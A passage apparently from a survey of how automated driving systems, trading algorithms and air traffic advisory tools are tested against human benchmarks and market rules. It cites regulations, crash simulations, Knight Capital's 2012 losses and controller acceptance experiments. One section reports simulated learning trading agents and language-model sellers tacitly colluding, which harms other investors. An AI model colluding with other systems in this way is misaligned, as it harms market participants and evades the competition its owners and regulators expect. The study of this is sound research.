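There is no settled way for a manufacturer to show that a vehicle meets the human benchmark. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers could compare the vehicle with a model of a driver, assess it against a list of good driving behaviours, or do both, and the authority would not presume either method to be better. They would have to explain their choice and allow for national differences. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two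 companies could meet the same benchmark using quite different ideas of a careful driver.

### When the rules take effect

The two texts belong to different treaties and have different legal force.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU countries, UK, Japan, South Korea | US, Canada, China |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may turn into its own law |
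| Timing | Expected around the end of January 2027 | Established by the June 2026 vote; binding only through national law |

UN News reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends.

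The GTR has no such date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that signed the 1998 treaty should start its own process for adopting the text and give written reasons if it finds that it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a braking distance meets that requirement more easily than a comparison with a careful person.

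China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, its representative had described the national rules as based on the draft GTR but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations.

Mutual recognition makes the vagueness of the benchmark more important. If a regulation sets a braking distance, any competent laboratory should get much the same result, so it hardly matters which country runs the test. But two authorities could read the same safety case and reasonably disagree. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities applied to those that accept another country's approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. Every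 other country therefore depends on that authority's judgement.

Compliance with traffic law is harder to recognise across borders because the law differs by country. The approval form for an older rule, UN Regulation 157, lists countries individually and records whether the manufacturer has declared that an assessment found the system compliant with each country's traffic rules. Even when one approval covers the car's engineering in many countries, its conformance to traffic law has to be established separately for each.

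### Great Britain's self-driving test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle in Great Britain needs type approval and then an authorisation to drive itself. International standards are likely to shape the technical requirements for type approval, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), while the Act governs authorisation, operators' licences and supervision in service. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* identifies the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) as the authorising body.

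To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, "safely" and "legally". The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An occasional infraction doesn't disqualify a vehicle, which leaves room for justified departures from the rules, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a child.

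The Act gives that task largely to a statement of safety principles, which the government must write with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June for a consultation that closed on 9 September, proposed ten principles. In brief, a self-driving vehicle should:

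1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without disproportionately raising the risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
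9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The first principle sets a higher standard than the Act's definition of "legally", because much of the Highway Code is advice. Collenette and colleagues' "morally bankrupt" car, which obeyed the "musts" and ignored the "shoulds", would not meet it. The fifth principle separately requires predictability. The two principles usually support each other, but they conflict where most drivers ignore a rule, as with rolling stops. The draft does not rank the principles and leaves the authority to judge such conflicts.

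Under the tenth principle, anyone who compares a vehicle with human drivers, or uses data from them, should choose drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obedient to traffic rules. A similar filter would remove most of the traffic on the German motorways that Maierhofer and colleagues studied. The careful driver in the benchmark is therefore partly a legal ideal, and a car that copies that driver may be less predictable to other road users.

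The statement will matter most once the full scheme is running. *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, the UK government's guidance for the emergency services, gives the date as late 2027. Until then, companies can run driverless pilots under special permits.

### How safe is safe enough

In their 2022 report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed three candidate standards. An automated vehicle could be:

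- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The average driver is the least demanding of the three standards, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The fault-based standard is probably the strictest. Even a careful driver sometimes makes mistakes, but a vehicle that met the fault-based standard would crash only when it was not at fault. The UN requirement that a car's driving "shall not cause a collision" is closer to this standard than to the careful-driver standard, although the same rules use the careful driver as their general benchmark.

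Everyone who answered the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. Some thought all three standards were too low. The Law Commissions recommended that ministers choose the standard and publish it.

The government of the day proposed holding automated vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful human driver. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Several opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one. Many respondents asked what "careful and competent" would mean for a machine.

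The Department for Transport kept the careful-driver standard in 2026. Its main argument against a higher standard was that nobody had defined one. When the department asked what a better-than-careful driver would do, people mostly described behaviour that others had already listed for a careful driver. A higher British standard could also add requirements on top of the UN rules and delay vehicles that might prevent crashes. That delay is harmful if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, but the authority has not yet established that they are.

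Some respondents suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce enough evidence. Suppose human drivers have one injury collision per million miles, and an automated fleet's true rate is 20% lower. The fleet would need to drive about 144 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would take nearly 80 years to cover that distance.

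Even with enough miles, the department would lack a good human crash rate to compare with the vehicle's. Human crash rates vary by type of road, local data are sparse, and some police forces have unreliable collision records. Crash statistics also arrive too late to inform the decision.

These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the condition of entry, but they are less persuasive once thousands of vehicles are in service. In a second document with the same main title, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department summarised 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents proposed judging the quality of the engineering before deployment and comparing the vehicles with human drivers afterwards, as data accumulated. The Act allows for something similar by requiring ministers to assess the fleet's performance every year.

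The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, needs its own evidence because a test of how one vehicle drives can't detect a change in how much people travel. A fleet with a crash rate per mile 20% below that of human drivers would still have 4% more crashes if cheap, convenient travel led people to cover 30% more miles.

### The driver in UN Regulation 157

An assessor can define a careful driver precisely by using a model. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), does this for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane. It includes two driver models as guidance on which collisions a system should avoid. The system should prevent any crash that a competent and careful driver could have prevented.

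The first model driver can only brake. When another vehicle cuts in, the model works with these values:

- The driver notices the manoeuvre when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, because vehicles normally wander that far.
- The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
- Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car begins to slow.
- Braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².
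- A cut-in counts as dangerous if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

In this example, an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car in the next lane at 40 km/h starts to move across at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The automated car is closing the gap at 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s. The regulation's driver would respond as follows:

1. During the 0.4 seconds of risk evaluation, the other car moves a further 0.4 m sideways and the gap shrinks by 2.2 m.
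2. During the next 0.75 seconds, it shrinks by 4.2 m.
3. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by 2.9 m, and the closing speed falls to 3.3 m/s.
4. Full braking removes the remaining difference in speed in 0.43 seconds, over another 0.7 m.

The total is 10 m. If the gap is larger than that when the other car leaves its normal path, the model driver avoids the collision, so the automated car must too. If the gap is 8 m, the model driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 18 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

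An automated vehicle can often do better than the model driver. With the same brakes but a total delay of half a second, it would need a gap of only 6.4 m. UNECE expected automated systems to prevent some collisions that the model driver could not, but matching the model doesn't require it. A manufacturer could meet the benchmark with a car that hit the other vehicle from 8 m, even if the car's sensors and brakes could have prevented the crash.

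The model driver also doesn't react until a hazard appears. A careful person who sees a car coming up behind a slow lorry in the next lane may slow down before the car starts to change lanes. The second model partly addresses this by braking gently as a risk develops, rather than only in an emergency.

A benchmark with exact values is easy to apply, but it may still describe a careful driver poorly. Researchers replayed 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving, all involving cut-ins, with each model in place of the human driver. Both models behaved rather differently from the people. One generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in some encounters where they had not.

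The models also cover only three situations: another vehicle cutting in, the vehicle ahead braking suddenly, and the vehicle ahead leaving the lane to reveal a slower one. Testing at a junction full of cyclists would require building and validating another model.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built a reference driver for a wider range of conflicts. The company calls this model of a sober, alert driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

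The model driver expects others to behave normally and responds once enough evidence has built up against that expectation, so its reaction time varies. For example, it expects a car waiting at a side road to keep waiting. If the car lurches out, the evidence builds quickly and the model driver responds sooner than if the car creeps forward. Conventions therefore affect the benchmark, because they determine what the driver expects and how soon a breach becomes obvious.

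In 2022, Waymo published simulations based on fatal crashes in Arizona. In 16 cases, it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with a model of a constantly attentive human driver and then with its own software. The model driver avoided 10 of the crashes and the software avoided 12. A difference of two is too small to show which is better, and Waymo designed both. Still, the results suggest that constant attention alone would prevent many deaths.

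The Department for Transport thinks an "ideal human driver" without distraction or fatigue may resemble the careful and competent driver under some definitions. No human driver is always attentive, so this ideal is a stricter comparison than an ordinary careful person. An authority that accepted this model would still need to check its assumptions independently, since a manufacturer can make the test easier to pass by giving its reference driver slower reactions.

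Comparing a car with a reference driver mainly tests how well the car escapes from a conflict, but much of careful driving is avoiding conflicts in the first place. A car that tailgates but brakes very well could score highly in simulated emergencies, so an assessor also has to observe how it drives in normal traffic.

### Assessment by driving examiners

In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs the driving test, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) to adapt the framework examiners use to judge ordinary driving into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. The agencies will use the competencies first for companies seeking permission to run pilots, and the Department for Transport expects them to support full authorisation later. Besides the examiners' view, the VCA's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists cyber security, software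 updates and the way the company manages its operation as parts of the assessment.

An examiner can assess things a braking model leaves out, such as whether a car positions itself sensibly, gives a cyclist enough room or makes its intentions clear. Examiners also mark undue hesitation as a fault, so a car that always yields would do badly.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to be admitted to the examiner training programme at the CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. This makes a vague phrase definite, because the CBR already has to decide which applicants are good enough. The standard is also clearly higher than that for a newly licensed driver. Participants in British public workshops liked a comparable idea, the advanced driving exam.

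Examiners are less consistent than the braking model, which always gives the same result for the same cut-in. Two examiners might disagree about whether a car hesitated too long. A drive of an hour or two also covers very few situations. It makes sense for an authority to use models for emergencies that it can simulate thousands of times, and examiners for the everyday conduct that nobody has managed to quantify.

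### From careful behaviour to safety

The Department for Transport supports its behavioural approach by arguing that if each automated vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve.

A driving examiner can judge fairly well from a person's behaviour whether she will drive safely. If a candidate stops for one pedestrian, the examiner can assume that she would stop for another in a different coat. London and Danks argued that the same assumption is not safe for software. An automated vehicle might respond perfectly to every pedestrian in the test and still fail to detect one carrying a large sheet of cardboard.

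Some invented figures show how far the inference can go wrong. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash per 5 million miles. An automated car has half that rate in ordinary driving, but a rare perception fault causes an additional serious crash every 4 million miles. In total, the car has 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, 75% more than the careful drivers' 0.2. In a road test of 1,000 miles, the chance of meeting the fault is about one in 4,000. An examiner would almost certainly see the car drive better than a careful person, and would pass it.

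Every car running the same software also shares its defects, whereas one human driver's lapse of attention doesn't make other drivers inattentive. A bad update could introduce a new defect to the whole fleet overnight.

Some respondents to the department's call for evidence thought the process relied too much on safety cases written by manufacturers, with less independent scrutiny than new medicines receive. Others pointed out that the public expects more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, much as it expects more of railways and airlines, where a system and its operator are responsible for safety.

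The department accepts part of the objection. It expects automated vehicles to behave differently from people in some situations, which may introduce new risks in mixed traffic. It also says it is unrealistic to expect no collisions. But it replies that the behavioural principles are only one layer of the scheme. Type approval under the UN rules would examine how the system deals with faults, and whether the manufacturer has looked for failures that no driving test would reveal. The ninth principle requires the vehicle to detect when it is approaching its limits and respond safely. Once vehicles are in service, the authorities can demand data, investigate incidents and impose sanctions.

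This is a reasonable defence of the scheme as a whole, but it doesn't show that careful behaviour is enough. In the example, the driving test is almost no help in finding the perception fault. The engineering evidence might reveal it if somebody thought to simulate pedestrians carrying cardboard. Otherwise, the fault will be discovered on the road. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, called the UN rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

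The harm the fault does before then depends on the size of the fleet. A thousand cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have such a crash about every 40 days. Fifty cars would have one about every 800 days, so a small pilot could easily end without revealing the problem. But if engineers needed 60 days after the first crash to find the cause, and the cars kept running, the large fleet would have an average of 1.5 more such crashes in that time and the small fleet would have fewer than 0.1. An authority that lets a fleet grow in steps gives the manufacturer time to correct what the tests missed, as long as the authority can stop the cars when a serious fault appears.

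## Testing trading algorithms against market rules

In finance, the law already requires firms to release a system gradually and to be able to stop it at once, the two precautions that limit the harm from a faulty fleet. In the EU, a firm that launches a trading algorithm, a program that decides which orders to send to a market, must cap the algorithm's activity before launch and be able to cancel all its orders immediately. The firm must also carry out a "conformance test", though the law uses "conformance" in a much narrower sense than the word has on the road.

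A trading venue is an exchange or a similar platform that brings buyers and sellers together. For each share, its computer keeps an order book, which lists the prices and quantities that traders are currently offering. When a new order arrives, the venue's matching logic pairs it with the best-priced order on the other side. Market makers are firms that commit to keeping offers in the book. According to NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, a registered market maker must publish prices and amounts at which it will buy and sell throughout the trading day.

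The venue's software enforces many of the rules itself. It rejects an order in the wrong format before it reaches the order book, whereas a car can drive through a stop sign. Other rules, including the market maker's duty, depend on firms following them and supervisors checking that they do.

### Before an algorithm trades in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, sets general duties for algorithmic trading in Article 17. The PRA Rulebook's *Algorithmic Trading* (2018), which carries them into British rules, requires trading systems to be resilient, stay within suitable limits and not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The details are in a technical standard known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). A firm has to take these steps:

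1. It sets out how it will develop and test the algorithm, and senior management names someone to authorise its release.
2. It runs a conformance test with the venue's system, and repeats the test whenever the algorithm or the venue's system changes materially.
3. In an environment separate from live trading, it tests that the algorithm does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and still works in a stressed market.
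4. It limits the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it may use.
5. It installs pre-trade controls, which block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume. A throttle also disables any strategy that has run a set number of times, until a member of staff turns it back on.
6. It installs a "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once.

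Once the algorithm is trading, staff monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. In a yearly self-assessment, the firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Its risk managers write a validation report, which senior management approves.

RTS 6 does not require an authority to approve the algorithm, so testing under it isn't certification in the strict sense. It is closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

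### What the conformance test covers

The conformance test must verify that the algorithm interacts with the venue's matching logic as intended and adequately processes the data it receives from the venue. An algorithm passes if, for example, it sends a valid order, processes the reply that half the order has been filled, and correctly cancels the rest.

An algorithm that bought every share on offer at any price could also pass, because all its messages would be valid and the test doesn't measure its effect on the market. RTS 6 assigns that question to the third step, the separate environment, where it is much harder to answer. A firm can replay a day of recorded trading, but the traders in the recording can't react to the new algorithm's orders. Chen and colleagues' drone simulations had the same weakness, since the other aircraft followed preset paths. The annual stress test doesn't measure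 the effect on the market either, because its two compulsory parts test whether the firm's own systems can cope with the load.

### The American market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule concerns the orders a broker sends more than the program that produced them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that automatic controls must stop any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, or that appears to be a mistake. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

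The rule ended "naked" access, in which customers used a broker's identity to send orders straight to an exchange without any filter. Some brokers had relied only on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

RTS 6 requires both tests of the algorithm and controls on its orders, while the American rule relies mainly on the controls. These controls can stop a runaway algorithm before anyone understands what has gone wrong, but they only stop orders that cross a limit somebody thought to set.

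### Penny bids in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. Some shares fell much further, and many trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those before the fall. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

A significant proportion of the cancelled trades involved stub quotes, which the SEC (2010) defines as offers so far from the market price that nobody intends them to be executed. Market makers had to keep offers to buy and to sell in the book. When they didn't want to trade, they could meet this duty by offering to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. Suppose the order book for a share contains these offers to buy:

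| Quantity | Price |
|---|---|
| 300 shares | $40.00 |
| 200 shares | $39.95 |
| 1,000 shares (stub quote) | $0.01 |

A trader sends an order to sell 600 shares at the best price available. The first 300 shares sell for $40.00 each, the next 200 for $39.95 and the last 100 for one cent. Even at that price, the matching logic has worked correctly and the market maker has met its obligation. In testimony to Congress printed in the Los Angeles Times (2010), the SEC observed that automated trading systems "follow their coded logic regardless of outcome", whereas people would probably have prevented such trades.

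Stub quotes made the worst prices possible once the serious bids had gone, though they did not start the fall. The duty to quote was meant to ensure that someone was always ready to trade, but its wording required only that a quote exist. This was common knowledge in the market. The exchange NYSE Arca even offered an order type that automatically bid one cent and asked for twice the previous day's closing price.

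The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010) replaced this formal duty with numerical limits. From December 2010, market makers in most large companies' shares had to quote within 8% of the best price in the national market for most of the day, and within 20% near the opening and close. For smaller companies, the limit was 30%. A quote could drift another 1.5 percentage points before the market maker had to replace it. In the example, the market maker would have to bid at least $36.80.

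The change removed absurd prices, but it did not force market makers to trade when they did not want to. Nasdaq planned to generate quotes at the edge of the permitted band on a market maker's behalf, so a firm could still comply with a bid that it hoped nobody would accept. The band also moves with the market, so if the best bid falls to $20, a bid of $18.40 is enough. Circuit breakers separately deal with sudden falls by pausing trading in a share whose price moves more than 10% in five minutes.

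Under Article 17, European law also requires a firm whose algorithm makes markets to sign an agreement with the venue. The British version of the standard, from the UK's financial conduct regulator (FCA, 2019), requires quotes of comparable size at competitive prices for at least half of daily trading hours. One of the standard's two goals is to make the apparent supply of buyers and sellers more predictable (European Commission, 2017). However, a market maker is free to leave for the other half of the day, and may do so when prices are falling.

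### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold, so it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

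In July 2012, Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had activated the old code. They installed the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had finished.

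From 212 customer orders, the program produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trades also affected other traders, because in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and prices moved by more than 10%.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but staff didn't generally read messages of that type. Once trading began, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

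The individual orders looked ordinary. The trades averaged about 100 shares, and the exchanges accepted and matched them. A conformance test would probably have found nothing wrong, especially if Knight had run it through one of the seven good servers. The error was visible only in the total, because far more orders left the program than entered it, and Knight had no control that compared the two.

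A limit on total positions could have stopped the losses almost immediately. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second. RTS 6 now permits a five-second delay before an alert appears, and at that rate the positions would have reached about $12 million by then.

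Unlike the market makers in the flash crash, Knight broke an existing rule. Rule 15c3-5 required it to block duplicate orders and orders that would exceed its financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls met the rule, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They hadn't considered what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied.

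Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. RTS 6, which the European Commission adopted four years after the incident, addresses many of the same weaknesses. It requires firms to have a designated person review each material change, to record who made and approved it, and to throttle repeated trades. But each firm still assesses itself, so a reviewer who only confirms that controls exist could repeat Knight's mistake.

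### Collusion without an agreement

Knight would have stopped its program had it understood what the program was doing. But a learning algorithm may harm a market while making money just as its owner wants. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this possibility with simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

In their model, several speculators trade the same asset, each with private information about its value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders, some of which are random. If the speculators trade aggressively on their information, the price moves close to the true value and leaves them little profit. They earn more as a group if they all hold back. But any one of them can earn more in a given round by trading aggressively while the others hold back, so in a competitive market the restraint should not last.

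Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of how profitable it expects each size of trade to be in each situation. The situation consists of the last price, the asset's last true value and its current value. In every round, the program does the following:

1. It usually chooses the trade with the highest expected profit, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.
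2. It observes its profit and the new situation.
3. It updates one entry in the table, using a weighted average of the old estimate and the new result.

The programs explored less over time, until they almost stopped. They couldn't communicate and didn't know who else was trading. Across a wide range of conditions, they still settled on restrained trading and earned more than they would have under competition.

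The programs reached this result in two ways. In the first, which occurred when there was little random trading and prices were informative, they came to use the price as a signal. While it moved only moderately, they all held back. When it moved sharply, usually because someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, and the extra profits disappeared. This works as a punishment, although nobody programmed it as one. Economists had already described the same pattern among rational traders.

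When prices were too noisy to serve as a signal, the programs traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose aggressive trading really earns 5 on average and cautious trading earns 4, and the program gives each new result a weight of 10%. One unlucky aggressive trade that loses 10 lowers the estimate from 5 to 3.5. The program then chooses cautious trading, and once exploration has faded, it never tries aggressive trading again, so the low estimate stays uncorrected. A lucky trade that earns 20 raises the estimate to 6.5, but the program keeps trading aggressively and later results correct the error. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity".

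Competition law is poorly suited to either case. Enforcers look for communication or evidence of a shared intention, because people have generally needed to talk to keep a cartel going. In these cases there are no messages to find, and each programmer may have asked only for the highest profit.

The tests in RTS 6 would probably miss the problem too. The programs send valid orders that are smaller than they would be under competition, so they are less likely to trigger a limit. Smaller orders also look prudent to a risk manager. A firm that tests only its own algorithm cannot see the effect, because the extra profit depends on what the other firms' algorithms do.

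In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling the behavior "collusion", which means a secret agreement, when there was no agreement. He has a point, and it would be hard to justify punishing a firm for trading too cautiously. But such caution harms other investors whatever it is called. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that it makes prices less informative and shares harder to trade.

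It is uncertain how often this happens in real markets. Q-learning is much simpler than the systems that large trading firms can build, and the simulated market is far simpler than a real one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that studies of algorithmic collusion have almost always given every firm the same algorithm and have mostly covered markets with two firms. Economic theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more firms. But real firms may come to rely on the same few AI models, which would make their algorithms more alike. In one set of simulated auctions described in the 2026 survey, sellers run by language models colluded more when they could communicate, and some models colluded more than others.

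### Supervising algorithms that learn

Existing law covers trading programs that learn. *MiFID II MiFIR series*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that algorithmic trading includes any system that sets the timing, price or other features of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition depends on what the program decides, so it applies whether a person wrote the strategy or the program learned it. Guidance on RegAlert, which refers to a 2022 clarification by the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, takes a similar approach. Its examples include analysing market conditions, rebalancing a portfolio and adjusting trades to a measure of risk.

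Dou and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the SEC had recently approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5 mostly serve stability, because they are designed to stop errors, overloads and runaway orders.

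Lawmakers have concentrated on algorithms that set prices for goods and services. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) cites 2025 proposals in California and New York to ban algorithms outright, and one in Congress to ban communication between them. The programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations never communicated, so a ban on communication would not have changed the results.

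A more useful test would run several firms' algorithms together in a simulated market and compare their profits with what competition would produce. No firm could do this alone because it doesn't have its rivals' code, but a supervisor or trading venue might be able to. The supervisor would still have to estimate the competitive profit for a real market, whereas Dou and colleagues could calculate it because they had built their market themselves.

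## Checking whether people accept and predict the system

An exchange's computer matches any valid order, whoever or whatever sent it, but an air traffic controller can ignore a program's advice and a traveller can refuse to ride in a driverless car. A pedestrian has to guess what the car will do before stepping off the kerb. Conformance should help in each case if people find it easier to accept and predict a machine that behaves as they do. Researchers have tested this with controllers, passengers and members of the public, with mixed results.

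Most of these experiments measure acceptance rather than warranted trust. A controller accepts advice when she acts on it. Her trust is warranted only if the advice is usually good and she would refuse bad advice.

### Replaying controllers' own decisions

Air traffic controllers look for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless one of them changes course or speed. Programs can suggest solutions, but controllers have often been reluctant to use them. The European research project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of solving a conflict, which the researchers called strategic conformance.

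No program could reliably imitate a particular controller, so the researchers used recordings instead. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes the procedure:

1. Sixteen controllers in Ireland, including three trainees, resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Each conflict came up four times, but the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints to disguise it.
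2. The researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice.
3. In the fourth week, the controllers met the same conflicts again, this time with what they believed was an automated assistant. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and half was a colleague's different but safe one.
4. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on a colleague's. They also responded faster to advice based on their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9, and said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays. All the advice was workable and came from the same group of people, so the most likely reason for the difference is that the advice matched the controller's own solution.

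The amount of traffic had almost as large an effect. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice when the airspace was busy and 57.0% when it was quiet. Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the advice suits controllers or that they have too little time to evaluate it fully.

The experiment couldn't show whether controllers would have caught bad advice, because it contained none. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn mention an earlier study of students using an automated diagnostic aid that was wrong 20% of the time. One group agreed with it in most trials, even when it was wrong. An assessor could check for this by mixing some faulty advice into the test. If controllers accepted 90% of the good advice and 85% of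 the bad, their acceptance would be almost no evidence that the advice was good.

### Why controllers turned down their own solutions

The controllers also rejected about a quarter of the advice based on their own solutions. TU Delft's project summary, *MUFASA 2*, reports 61 rejections out of 256 (23.8%), while Westin reports 64 (25%). Some of this advice averaged several of a controller's solutions, so controllers were not always rejecting something they had done. Even so, the rate was high enough that the researchers ran a follow-up in 2015 with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, to test three possible explanations.

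The 14 controllers were inconsistent. Each solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other scenarios in between. Eleven fairly consistently steered the aircraft they moved first behind the other one, or fairly consistently in front of it, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay reproduces the exact turn, so it can match what a controller did last month and still differ from what she would do today.

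Another possibility was that controllers distrust machines. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a colleague or automation. They accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, which left too few rejections to compare the two labels. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and closer to their own solutions, although the advice was identical. Two controllers agreed that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

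The researchers also wondered whether the display had made the advice hard to understand. The nine trainees tried a more informative display and said it helped them understand the reasons for a solution, but they accepted the same share of advice with either display. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own solutions and 12 of 18 that did not. The higher acceptance of matching suggestions follows the pattern in Ireland, but a difference of two decisions is too small to confirm it.

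Westin and colleagues concluded that inconsistency could explain the rejections, but did not show that it did. If they are right, a machine designed to match one person's habits has an unstable target. A published convention, such as turning right when two aircraft meet head-on, is the same for every pilot every day.

The team also suggested that such programs could match each controller closely at first, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grew. This makes sense if the program has better solutions, but the same method would also win trust for a poor one. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. An authority should therefore examine a program's performance separately, before its users grow comfortable with it.

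### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, replaced the recordings with advice from computer models. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the experiment, which dates from 2022. It involved 34 controllers, but data errors left 32 to analyse, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, an automated agent managed the traffic and suggested a change of heading for one aircraft in each conflict. The suggestion was of one of three kinds:

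- personal advice, based on that controller's earlier solutions;
- group advice, from a model trained on many controllers' solutions;
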